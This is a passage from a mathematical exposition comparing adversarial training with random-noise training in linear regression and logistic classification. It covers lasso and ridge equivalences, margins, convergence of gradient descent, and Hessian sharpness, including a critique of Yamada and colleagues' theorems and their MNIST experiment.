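The second expression, averaged over the data, is the objective of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the squared error. Bishop's link between noise and Tikhonov regularisation is exact here at any noise level, because the term he dropped contains second derivatives of the output, which are zero for a linear model.

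The formula depends on the noise only through its variance. Uniform noise in the L∞ cube has variance $\varepsilon^2/3$ per coordinate, so it also gives ridge regression, which penalizes the L2 norm. The worst-case perturbation in the same cube penalizes the L1 norm instead. If the noise has the same root-mean-square L2 length as an L2-bounded adversarial perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, then $\sigma = \varepsilon/\sqrt d$ and the noise penalty is $1/d$ of the $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$ term in the adversarial loss.

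The L1 norm tends to produce sparse weights, meaning many are exactly zero. Its push toward zero does not weaken as a weight shrinks, so a feature that reduces the error only slightly gets a weight of zero. Ridge regression shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) pointed out that L∞ adversarial training gives sparse solutions, which earlier work had not clearly stated.

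In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) compared L∞ adversarial training with the lasso, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the squared error and is the usual way to fit a linear model with few non-zero weights. They plotted each weight against the strength of the penalty on a data set of 442 diabetes patients with 10 measurements each, and the curves for the two methods were almost indistinguishable. L2 adversarial training likewise resembled ridge regression, except that its weights reached exactly zero at a finite $\varepsilon$.

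The resemblance to the lasso becomes an exact equivalence under some conditions. Suppose that all targets are positive, that every feature averages zero over the data, and that the weights are small enough for no prediction $w^\top x$ to exceed its target in size. Then every residual is positive, and the residuals average to the mean target $\bar y$ whatever the weights. The average adversarial loss becomes

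$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 + 2\varepsilon\bar y\,\|w\|_1 + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2 ,$$

and its minimiser is also a lasso solution for some $\lambda$. Outside these conditions, the average size of the residuals changes with the weights and the correspondence is only approximate.

The dependence on the residuals has a practical use. A good $\lambda$ for the lasso is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in the targets, which the analyst seldom knows. In adversarial training, the average residual multiplies the L1 norm, so the penalty grows automatically when the targets are noisier. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound on prediction error that holds once

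$$\varepsilon > 3\,\frac{\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty}{\|\xi\|_1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\xi$ is the vector of noise in the targets. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the condition on $\varepsilon$ stays the same. On a data set of wheat genomes, they set $\varepsilon$ from this formula with randomly generated noise in place of the unknown $\xi$. The result predicted about as well as a lasso whose $\lambda$ they had tuned by cross-validation. Noise training lacks this property, since its penalty $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$ does not depend on the residuals.

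### When adversarial training fits the data exactly

The factor $|r|$ has a second effect, which a single example makes visible. Take an input of length 1 with target 1, and an L2 bound. The best weights lie along the input, so write $w = ax$. The adversarial loss is the square of

$$|1-a| + \varepsilon|a| ,$$

which is smallest at $a = 1$ if $\varepsilon < 1$ and at $a = 0$ if $\varepsilon > 1$. Adversarial training therefore fits the example perfectly until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, and then abruptly drops the weights to zero. The noise loss $(1-a)^2 + \sigma^2a^2$ is smallest at $a = 1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.8 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.5 for $\sigma = 1$. These weights shrink smoothly, and for positive $\sigma$ they never reach either extreme.

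The difference comes from how a small residual affects the two losses. Reducing the weights slightly from a perfect fit lowers the noise penalty in proportion to the reduction, while the squared error rises only with the square of the reduction. Some reduction therefore always lowers the loss. In the adversarial loss, the same change raises the term $2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_*$ in proportion to the residual. It also lowers $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, but this decrease has an extra factor of $\varepsilon$, so at small $\varepsilon$ the increase is larger and the perfect fit remains optimal.

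Ribeiro and colleagues prove the general version for models with more weights than examples, provided that the $n$ inputs are linearly independent. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest dual norm, called the *minimum-norm interpolator*, minimises the adversarial loss if and only if $0 < \varepsilon \le \bar\varepsilon$, where

$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}, \qquad \hat\alpha = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1}\ \alpha^\top y .$$

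The weight norm that bounds how far a perturbation can shift the prediction determines which interpolator adversarial training finds. Training against L2-bounded perturbations therefore gives the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm, and training against L∞-bounded perturbations gives the one with the smallest L1 norm. Ridge regression and the lasso, respectively, approach these two solutions only as their penalties go to zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error fell suddenly to zero at the predicted $\bar\varepsilon$ under adversarial training, but declined gradually under ridge and lasso.

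The zero vector minimises the adversarial loss if and only if $\varepsilon \ge \|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$. Noise training shrinks the weights towards zero as $\sigma$ grows, but the weights equal zero at a finite $\sigma$ only if the features and the targets are uncorrelated.

An attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises an interpolator's root-mean-square test error by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the attack's norm. This gives good protection only if the norm used in training matches the attack. An interpolator with a small L2 norm can have an L1 norm up to $\sqrt d$ times larger, which leaves it exposed to L∞ attacks. Interpolation also doesn't guarantee good predictions. With Gaussian noise in the targets and enough data, the $\varepsilon$ that the prediction bound requires is above $\bar\varepsilon$. On the wheat data with 1,000 features, tuned L∞ adversarial training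 predicted much better than the interpolator with the smallest L1 norm, although the difference shrank as the number of features grew.

### Classification: finite and unbounded weights

For classification, let $m_i = y_i w^\top x_i$ be the margin on example $i$ and take the exponential loss $e^{-m_i}$, which the logistic loss approaches when the margin is large. Under Gaussian noise, $-y_i w^\top\delta$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$, and the average of $e^z$ for such a variable is $e^{\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2/2}$. This factor is the same for every example. An adversary cuts every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which also multiplies every loss by a common factor. Taking logarithms of the total loss gives

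$$\text{Gaussian noise:}\quad \ln\sum_i e^{-m_i} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2, \qquad\qquad \text{adversary:}\quad \ln\sum_i e^{-m_i} + \varepsilon\|w\|_* .$$

The first penalty is quadratic in the size of the weights and the second is linear, and on separable data this decides whether the best weights are finite. Data are *separable* if some $w$ gives every example a positive margin. Define the *geometric margin* of a classifier as its smallest margin divided by $\|w\|_*$. This is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example, measured in the norm that bounds the shift. Let $\gamma$ be the largest geometric margin that any $w$ achieves. Then

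$$-\gamma\|w\|_* \;\le\; \ln\sum_i e^{-m_i}$$

for every $w$, and in the best direction the right-hand side exceeds the left by at most $\ln n$. Without perturbations, the loss therefore keeps falling as the weights grow. The quadratic noise penalty eventually outgrows any linear gain, so noise training has finite optimal weights for every $\sigma > 0$. The adversarial objective behaves like $(\varepsilon - \gamma)\|w\|_*$ in the best direction, which falls without limit when $\varepsilon < \gamma$. When $\varepsilon > \gamma$ it eventually rises in every direction, and finite optimal weights exist. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove this division for a general norm.

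Geometrically, an adversary with $\varepsilon < \gamma$ cannot push any example across the maximum-margin boundary, so the perturbed data stay separable and scaling up that boundary's weights always lowers the loss. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some noisy copies of every example fall on the wrong side of any boundary, and the loss on those copies grows without limit as the weights are scaled up.

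### A worked example with two points

Two points in the plane show how the directions of the weights differ. Feng and Paudice use the points $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, both labelled $+1$, with an L∞ adversary at $\varepsilon = 1/4$. The table extends their example to other kinds of training, with the exponential loss and no intercept. Its last two columns give the distance from the decision boundary to the nearer point in each norm.

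| Training | Direction of $w$ | Length of $w$ | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.894, 0.447) | unbounded | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| L2 adversary, $\varepsilon < 0.559$ | (0.894, 0.447) | unbounded | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| L2 adversary, $\varepsilon = 0.6$ | (0.833, 0.553) | 5.2 | 0.555 | 0.400 |
| L∞ adversary, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | (0.936, 0.351) | unbounded | 0.556 | 0.432 |
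| L∞ adversary, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | (1, 0) | unbounded | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | (0.894, 0.448) | 55.9 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.25$ | (0.852, 0.523) | 9.4 | 0.557 | 0.405 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | (0.804, 0.594) | 0.62 | 0.551 | 0.394 |

Ordinary training converges to the direction with the largest L2 geometric margin. The point $(1/2, 1/4)$ alone determines this direction, because the other point lies further from the boundary. An L2 adversary lowers the L2 geometric margin of every classifier by the same $\varepsilon$, so the same direction has the largest margin until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.559.

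An L∞ adversary lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which for weights of a given length is larger when they are spread over several coordinates. As long as both weights are positive, the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both coordinates of each point. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the nearer point becomes $(0.4, 0.15)$, and the best weights are proportional to it. At $\varepsilon = 1/4$ the second coordinate of that point is zero, and so is the best weight on it. For a data set with a single example, Feng and Paudice prove that the best weight on coordinate $j$ has the sign of $x_j$ and a magnitude proportional to $|x_j| - \varepsilon$, and is zero if $|x_j| \le \varepsilon$. This sparsity is the classification counterpart of the lasso's.

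Gaussian noise turns the weights the other way. Setting the gradient of its objective to zero gives

$$\sigma^2 w = \sum_i p_i\,y_i x_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of example $i$ in the total loss. When $\sigma$ is small the weights are long, the nearer point accounts for almost all the loss, and the direction is close to that of ordinary training. More noise shortens the weights and evens out the shares, so the direction moves towards the average of the points, $(0.8, 0.6)$. An L2 adversary stronger than 0.559 has the same effect, because its optimal weights satisfy the same equation with $\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$ on the left. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.625, the length of the average point, the optimal weights are zero.

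The distances in the table differ less than the directions do. Even at $\sigma = 1$, noise training achieves an L2 distance only about 1.5% below the best. Its L∞ distance is 0.394, compared with 0.500 for the classifier trained on L∞ attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The L1 norm can be at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the L2 norm in $d$ dimensions, which is only $\sqrt2$ here, so the choice of norm can matter much more in high dimensions.

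### Where gradient descent ends up

When the optimal weights are infinite, the objective alone doesn't determine the direction, and one has to follow the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that ordinary gradient descent on separable data tends to the direction with the largest L2 geometric margin. Li and colleagues extended this to adversarial training with $\varepsilon < \gamma$. For an L∞ attack, the limit is the *robust maximum-margin direction*

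$$u(\varepsilon) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\|u\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i u^\top x_i - \varepsilon\|u\|_1\big).$$

This mixes two norms, the L2 norm from gradient descent and the L1 norm from the attack. The limit therefore withstands L∞ attacks of size $\varepsilon$, but another classifier may withstand larger ones. In the two-point example at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit's L∞ margin is 0.432, while the largest possible is 0.500. As $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma$, the limit approaches the classifier with the largest L∞ margin.

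Li and colleagues assume the exponential loss, inputs of length at most 1, weights that start at zero and a small step size. Their bound on $1 - \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the weights and their limit, shrinks like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. For L2 attacks they also prove a much faster rate of $\ln T/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, but only if the trainer fixes $T$ in advance and sets $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma$ by a gap of order $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, which requires knowing $\gamma$. The faster rate also assumes that the examples nearest the boundary span the whole space, which is impossible with fewer examples than dimensions.

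The speed-up comes from a longer weight vector. The adversarial loss falls roughly like $1/t$, so $(\gamma-\varepsilon)\|w\|_2$ grows like $\ln t$ and the clean loss $e^{-\gamma\|w\|_2}$ falls like $t^{-\gamma/(\gamma-\varepsilon)}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.95\gamma$ the exponent is $-20$, compared with $-1$ for ordinary training. Li and colleagues ran this case on four points in the plane for 25,000 steps. The weights grew and the clean loss fell much faster than in ordinary training, and the direction approached its limit sooner. Noise training doesn't produce comparable growth because its optimal weights are finite.

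Feng and Paudice remove the restriction on the step size for L∞ attacks. According to them, the earlier theorem needs steps exponentially small in $\sqrt d$, whereas theirs allows any constant step. It uses the logistic loss and assumes only that the data remain separable under attack. The distance between the normalised weights and $u(\varepsilon)$ shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

$$\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t},$$

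where the earlier result gave $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$.

No better general rate is possible, because on the two-point data with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ the distance divided by this expression tends to 1. After the attack, the nearer point is $(1/4, 0)$ and no longer affects the second weight. The other point is $(1/4, 1/4)$ and keeps raising the second weight by smaller and smaller amounts. The first weight grows like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$. The ratio of the second to the first is still 0.19 at a million steps and 0.12 at a trillion, so a model trained for any practical time keeps some weight on a coordinate that the limiting classifier ignores.

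How fast the adversarial loss falls also depends heavily on the data. Feng and Paudice prove that for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, there is a separable data set on which the loss stays above a fixed positive constant for $T$ steps, whatever the step size. Their data set is a single example with one coordinate equal to 2 and many tiny ones. The best weight on each tiny coordinate is zero, but the attack's gradient changes sign there, so a constant step keeps overshooting. Together these oscillations outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. The construction needs $16T^4 + 1$ dimensions, or about 1.6 billion for 100 steps, so it rules out a guarantee for all separable data but does not imply that training is slow on ordinary data.

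### Why random draws secure little margin

The finite weights of noise training depend on the Gaussian's unbounded tails. If the noise stays inside a cube with $\varepsilon < \gamma$, every noisy copy remains on the correct side of the best boundary and the optimal weights are infinite, as they are under attack. For uniform noise in the cube and the exponential loss, the exact penalty is

$$\sum_j \ln\frac{\sinh a_j}{a_j}, \qquad a_j = \varepsilon|w_j| ,$$

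whereas the L∞ adversary's penalty is $\sum_j a_j$. For small $a_j$ the noise term is about $a_j^2/6$, the ridge penalty again. For large $a_j$ it is about $a_j - \ln(2a_j)$, which approaches the adversary's. One coordinate with $a_j = 0.1$ contributes 0.0017 to the noise penalty and 0.1 to the adversarial one, and at $a_j = 10$ the two figures are 7.0 and 10.

Bounded noise can therefore act like an attack in principle, but only when the weights are enormous. If the weights are spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates and $a_j = 10$ in each, an attack cuts the margin by more than 30,000. With weights that large, the average loss depends almost entirely on rare draws that point in the worst direction, and a training run of realistic length would never draw them.

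Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, work out how many draws it takes. They add noisy copies of the training examples, each shifted by a random vector of length $r$, and consider every linear classifier that labels all the original and noisy points correctly. Their measure is the smallest L2 geometric margin on the original points among these classifiers. This is the margin that the noisy copies guarantee by themselves, whichever of the classifiers a training algorithm picks. With $N$ copies in total, they prove that with probability at least $1-\eta$ it is at most

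$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/\eta)}{d}} .$$

We can see why by moving the best boundary towards one class until it first touches a noisy copy. Random shifts are nearly parallel to the boundary, so even the closest of $N$ copies is only about $r\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$ closer to the boundary than its original is. With ten million noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images ($d = 3072$), the guaranteed margin is at most 11% of $r$ with 95% probability. By the same formula, a guaranteed margin of half of $r$ would need more than $10^{165}$ copies.

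Longer noise requires far fewer draws. Rajput and colleagues show that the data stay separable, with high probability, as long as $r$ is below about $\gamma\sqrt{d/\ln N}$, where $N$ is now the number of copies per example. With about $d^2$ copies of each example and $r$ near this limit, every classifier that fits the noisy data has a margin of at least a constant fraction of $\gamma$, though the fraction in the proof is no more than a quarter. For CIFAR-10, this means about 9 million copies of each image and noise more than ten times as long as the margin it guarantees. Even longer noise can make the data inseparable. For a data set with one example per class, a length of about $15\gamma\sqrt d$ is enough once there are $16d$ copies of one of the points.

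These theorems cover the worst classifier that fits the data, and gradient descent usually finds a better one. In the two-point example, training with Gaussian noise came within 1.5% of the best L2 distance. The exponential number of draws reflects how few classifiers the noisy copies rule out, and does not predict how well logistic regression trained with noise will do.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) shows that training on adversarial examples can also be slow to produce a large margin if the learner may choose any classifier that fits them. In the paper's first setting, each round adds the worst shifts for the current classifier to the data, and the learner then picks any classifier that fits everything collected so far. Even with two training points, the learner can keep choosing classifiers with a small margin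 for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension $d$. This is possible because each new adversarial example excludes only classifiers close to the one it was built against, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many well-separated directions.

Charles and colleagues prove that logistic regression trained by gradient descent on L2 adversarial examples reaches a geometric margin of at least $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the largest possible margin. Ordinary gradient descent can need a number of steps exponential in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$, because its direction improves only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. The advantage of adversarial training is therefore largest when $\varepsilon$ is close to $\gamma$. If $\varepsilon$ is well below $\gamma$, ordinary training may reach that margin quickly without adversarial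 examples.

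## Exact results in linear models: the sharpness of the loss

The closed-form losses that determine a linear classifier's weights also give its sharpness when differentiated twice. Yamada and colleagues did this for logistic regression to compare adversarial training with training on random noise. They prove that for models trained against L2 attacks, a larger $\varepsilon$ in training makes the loss sharper (Theorem 1). For models trained on uniform random noise, they prove that the eigenvalues of the Hessian go to zero as the loss on each example goes to its minimum (Theorem 2). They conclude that adversarial shifts sharpen the loss much more than random ones do.

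That conclusion is usually right at equal, finite weights, and the difference can be very large. But the two theorems do not prove it, because they evaluate the Hessian in very different situations. The general formula for the Hessian makes this easier to see.

### The Hessian under an L2 attack

Take one example and let $z = y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$ be its margin after the attack. Let $s = 1/(1+e^{z})$ be the probability that the model then gives to the wrong class. Write $\hat w = w/\|w\|_2$ for the direction of the weights and $x' = x - y\varepsilon\hat w$ for the attacked input. The gradient of the loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ with respect to the weights is $-s\,y\,x'$, and differentiating once more gives the full adversarial Hessian

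$$\nabla^2_w \max_\delta L \;=\; s(1-s)\,x'x'^\top \;+\; \frac{s\,\varepsilon}{\|w\|_2}\,\big(I - \hat w\hat w^\top\big).$$

The term with $x'x'^\top$ is the fixed-example Hessian. The other term appears because $x'$ depends on $w$. It adds a curvature of $s\varepsilon/\|w\|_2$ in each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $w$, and none along $w$. The Hessian for a whole data set averages both terms over the examples. The matrix in brackets is the same for every example, so the full Hessian is the fixed-example Hessian plus a multiple of that matrix.

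The added curvature arises because the attack cuts the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and a step perpendicular to $w$ makes the weight vector longer. If $w$ has length 5 and moves sideways by 1, its new length is $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, so an attack with $\varepsilon = 1$ cuts the margin by a further 0.1. A perturbation fixed along the old weight direction would not cut it any further. In general, the extra cut is about $\varepsilon h^2/(2\|w\|_2)$ for a sideways step of length $h$, and multiplying by $s$, the slope of the loss, gives the curvature above.

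The same term grows without limit near $w = 0$, which makes the loss badly behaved there. To handle this in their convergence proof, Li and colleagues showed that for $\varepsilon$ below the largest L2 geometric margin $\gamma$, the first gradient step (of size 1) brings the weight norm to at least $\gamma$, and the norm never falls below $\gamma$ afterwards. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) bounds how fast the gradient of the adversarial loss can change as the weights move. For L2 attacks on linear classifiers, this bound exceeds the one for ordinary training by a term proportional to $\varepsilon$ divided by the smallest weight norm allowed, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ and the weight norm.

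*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that the curvature of the logistic loss grows with $\varepsilon$ at equal weights. However, the proof sets the norm of $w$ to 1 before differentiating, which removes the norm's contribution to the curvature and leaves only the change in $s(1-s)$.

For models in general, *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) derives a counterpart under the assumption that the loss is linear in the input over the range of the attack. The adversarial Hessian then equals the clean Hessian plus a positive semidefinite term that depends on how the input gradient changes with the weights. The paper infers that adversarial loss should always have more curvature than clean loss, but logistic regression has exceptions among examples that the model already misclassifies. For example, an attack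 that moves a margin from $-1$ to $-6$ lowers $s(1-s)$ from 0.197 to 0.0025, and the curvature along the input falls with it.

### The Hessian under random noise

For noise, the Hessian is the average of $s(1-s)(x+\delta)(x+\delta)^\top$ over the draws, with $s$ taken at the noisy input. A draw typically changes the margin by $\sigma\|w\|_2$. When that is small, $s$ barely varies between draws and the average is close to

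$$s(1-s)\,\big(x x^\top + \sigma^2 I\big).$$

Noise therefore adds about $s(1-s)\sigma^2$ in every direction. Yamada and colleagues obtain the same expression, with $\sigma^2 = \varepsilon^2/3$, for uniform noise in the L∞ cube, also by treating $s$ as independent of the noise.

To compare it with the attack, give the noise the same typical length, $\sigma = \varepsilon/\sqrt d$. If $s_a$ is the wrong-class probability under attack and $s_n$ the one under noise, the curvature that the moving attack adds exceeds the curvature that noise adds by a factor of

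$$\frac{s_a}{s_n(1-s_n)}\cdot\frac{d}{\varepsilon\|w\|_2}.$$

The dimension enters for the same reason as in the comparison of penalties.

### What the two theorems compare

Yamada and colleagues arrive at the general adversarial Hessian in their appendix, but their theorem uses it only at one kind of point. They require the gradient to be zero at *every example separately*, which is much stronger than requiring the average gradient to be zero. Since the gradient is $-s\,y\,x'$ and $s$ is positive at any finite weights, the attacked input $x'$ must be the zero vector. This means

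$$y\,x = \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}$$

for every example. All the inputs, after we flip the sign of those labelled $-1$, have to be the same vector, and its length has to be exactly $\varepsilon$. The attack then moves every example onto the decision boundary. Every margin is zero, $s$ is ½ and the loss is $\ln 2$, which is also the loss of a model whose weights are all zero.

At such a point the general formula reduces to theirs, which gives a curvature of $\varepsilon/(2\|w\|_2)$ in each direction perpendicular to $w$. The algebra is correct, but the result is hard to interpret as a statement about training, for two reasons. First, the condition holds only for inputs of length exactly $\varepsilon$, so comparing a large $\varepsilon$ with a small one means comparing two data sets. Second, the length of $w$ is undetermined because every positive multiple of $w$ has the same loss, $\ln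 2$, so the sharpness takes every positive value along a ray of equally good minima. Yamada and colleagues settle this by appealing to filter normalisation, which puts the two weight vectors on the same scale, and their ordering by $\varepsilon$ depends on that step.

Here too, the result depends entirely on which Hessian is used. With $x' = 0$, the fixed-example Hessian is zero for every $\varepsilon$, so all of the sharpness in Theorem 1 comes from the attack changing with the weights.

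The theorem on noise also requires a zero gradient at each example, but a noisy input is almost never the zero vector, so the condition can be met only if $s$ goes to zero. The weights then grow without limit and the loss goes to zero. For uniform noise this can happen if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the L∞ margin. Yamada and colleagues say that the same conclusion holds for Gaussian noise, but when training uses fresh Gaussian noise, the optimal weights are finite and the loss at those weights is positive, so the Hessian does not go to zero.

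So one theorem describes a model at chance level under attack, and the other a model with no loss left. Adversarial training on data that remain separable under attack belongs with the latter, and its Hessian vanishes as well. With the exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1, the results of Li and colleagues imply that the largest eigenvalue is at most

$$L_{\text{adv}}\Big((1+\varepsilon)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}\Big)$$

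after the first step, where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial loss. Since this loss falls roughly like $1/t$ after $t$ steps, so does the bound on sharpness. "The eigenvalues go to zero as the loss does" is therefore true of both kinds of training, and cannot distinguish them.

### A comparison at equal weights

The general formulas allow a fairer comparison, at the same finite weights and with shifts of the same length. Take $d = 784$, as in MNIST, an attack with $\varepsilon = 1$, weights of length 5 and an example with clean margin 6. The attack cuts the margin to 1, so $s$ is 0.269, and the moving attack adds a curvature of

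$$\frac{0.269 \times 1}{5} \approx 0.054$$

in each direction perpendicular to the weights. Gaussian noise of the same typical length has $\sigma^2 = 1/784$ and leaves the margin near 6, where $s(1-s)$ is 0.0025. It adds about 0.000003, or 17,000 times less.

The fixed-example Hessian leaves out the 0.054. The remaining difference between attack and noise is the factor $s(1-s)$, which is 0.197 at margin 1 and 0.0025 at margin 6, a ratio of about 80. Any other change that cut the margin from 6 to 1 would have the same effect on this factor.

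The omission matters more for some measures of sharpness than for others. The table is for an input of length 9, which is roughly typical of an MNIST image.

| Loss at the same weights | Largest eigenvalue | Curvature perpendicular to $w$ and $x$ | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.20 | 0.000003 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial, examples fixed | 15.65 | 0 | 15.65 |
| Adversarial, full | 15.70 | 0.054 | 57.8 |

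The movement of the attack barely changes the largest eigenvalue, because the input's large norm makes the term $s(1-s)\|x'\|_2^2$ far larger than the 0.054 that the movement adds. The trace sums this small addition over 783 perpendicular directions, so it makes up nearly three quarters of the total. Loss plots along random directions follow the trace, and Yamada and colleagues let the attack move in theirs. For weights like these, most of the curvature visible in such plots would therefore come from a term that the usual eigenvalue calculation leaves out.

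All four rows use the same weights, so they show only how the choice of loss changes the curvature. Adversarial training and noise training end up with different weights, so comparing the two methods requires measuring the curvature at each method's own solution.

### A comparison at each method's own solution

The two-point data set of the previous section, $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ with label $+1$, is small enough to work this out. With the exponential loss, an L2 adversary at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ has finite optimal weights of length 5.2. Gaussian noise of the same root-mean-square length ($\sigma = 0.42$) has optimal weights of length 3.4. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the average loss, each method measured on its own loss at its own optimum, is:

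| | Raw | Multiplied by $\|w\|_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.068 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial, examples fixed | 0.013 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial, full | 0.117 | 3.2 |

The loss is 1.7 times sharper after adversarial training than after noise training when measured by the full Hessian, but about five times flatter when measured by the fixed-example Hessian. Multiplying by the squared length of the weights, to express the steps relative to the size of $w$, does not change these orderings.

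The fixed-example figure is so low because the fixed-example Hessian is proportional to the squared length of the attacked inputs, and the attack has moved both points close to the origin, to $(0, -0.08)$ and $(0, 0.17)$. An attack of length 1 shortens an image of length 9 very little, so one should not expect the same reversal on MNIST.

A similar cancellation occurs when $\varepsilon$ is below the margin, where no finite optimum exists and models have to be compared after equal training. With a single example of length $\gamma = 1$, the exponential loss and very small gradient descent steps, ordinary training for a time $t$ (the step size times the number of steps) gives a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about $1/t$. Adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ has a loss about 100 times higher at the same time, but the squared length of its attacked input is 100 times smaller, so the largest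 eigenvalue of the fixed-example Hessian is also about $1/t$. At $t = 10{,}000$ it is 0.000100 for ordinary training and 0.000099 for adversarial training. The full Hessian for adversarial training gives 0.00019, because the attack moves with the weights and adds curvature in the perpendicular directions. This added curvature shrinks slightly faster than $1/t$ because the weights keep growing, and after $t \approx 810{,}000$ it no longer affects the largest eigenvalue. Training on random noise of the same length in 784 dimensions keeps the largest eigenvalue at about $1/t$ throughout this period.

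### L∞ attacks

Theorem 1 does not extend to the L∞ bound, which most adversarial training uses. Under this bound, the perturbation reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. This term is linear in $w$ near any point where no weight is zero, so the full and fixed-example Hessians are equal there. Kanai and colleagues prove that, as long as no weight changes sign, the bound on how fast the gradient changes is the same as for ordinary training.

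The curvature is instead concentrated in creases where a weight crosses zero. There, the attack on the corresponding coordinate flips from one side of the cube to the other, a distance of $2\varepsilon$, and the slope of the loss jumps by $2s\varepsilon$. Kanai and colleagues plot the loss for a single input $(-1, 1)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.6$. Under an L2 attack the surface is smooth except at the origin, while under an L∞ attack it has a crease along each axis.

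L∞ training favours weights of exactly zero, so its solutions can lie on one of these creases, where the Hessian doesn't exist and $\lambda_{\max}$ is undefined. A loss plot still shows the effect of the creases, because it takes finite steps. If there are many normally distributed weights and we add a random vector with the same distribution, scaled by $\alpha$, the L1 norm grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, just as the L2 norm does. The reduction in the margin therefore grows by the same factor under L∞ and L2 attacks, so plots can show an L∞ loss curving upwards even when the moving-attack term in its Hessian is zero.

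### The experiment on MNIST

Yamada and colleagues tested their results on logistic regression models that distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They trained against L2 attacks with $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and against L∞ attacks with $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 76.5/255 (0.3). They generated the attacks with PGD, using 40 steps in training and 100 in testing. For comparison, they trained on uniform random noise within the same L2 bounds and within L∞ bounds up to 16/255.

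In the filter-normalised plots, the adversarial curves became steeper as $\varepsilon$ grew, while the curves for random noise stayed nearly flat at every size. The top three eigenvalues of the Hessian also grew almost linearly with $\varepsilon$ for both kinds of attack. Yamada and colleagues computed these eigenvalues without normalising the weights, but they report that the norm of the weights changed little with $\varepsilon$.

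The near-linear growth is only weak evidence for the formula $\varepsilon/(2\|w\|_2)$, which they take it to confirm. The formula applies when every attacked example lies on the decision boundary, but these models still classified more than 99% of the L2-attacked training images correctly. The growth was also nearly linear under L∞ attacks, for which the formula's term is zero. The paper does not say whether the eigenvalue calculation held the adversarial inputs fixed. If it did, the term would be missing from the L2 results as well. The measurements do support the broader claim that sharpness increases with $\varepsilon$ in this task. Larger attacks leave more examples with small margins, which is enough to explain the increase using the general Hessian, but not why it should be linear.

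The $\sqrt d$ argument predicts the flat curves for noise. Noise of length 1 in 784 dimensions typically changes a margin by about $\|w\|_2/28$, so training with it was nearly the same as ordinary training. Yamada and colleagues also clipped the noisy images to the valid pixel range, which made the noise weaker than its nominal size. Their plots thus show that noise within the same bound as an attack does not noticeably sharpen the loss, but they do not show what noise with the same effect as an attack would do. Each plot also uses the loss that its model was trained on, so the contrast between the plots reflects both the difference in weights and a difference between the losses that exists even at equal weights.

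Yamada and colleagues also connect sharpness with generalisation in the same models. They measure the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy, both on images perturbed in the same way as in training.

| Training and test perturbation | $\varepsilon$ | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.89 | 99.95 | −0.06 |
| L2 attack | 1 | 99.49 | 99.62 | −0.13 |
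| L2 noise | 1 | 99.88 | 99.95 | −0.07 |
| L∞ attack | 16/255 | 99.72 | 99.76 | −0.05 |
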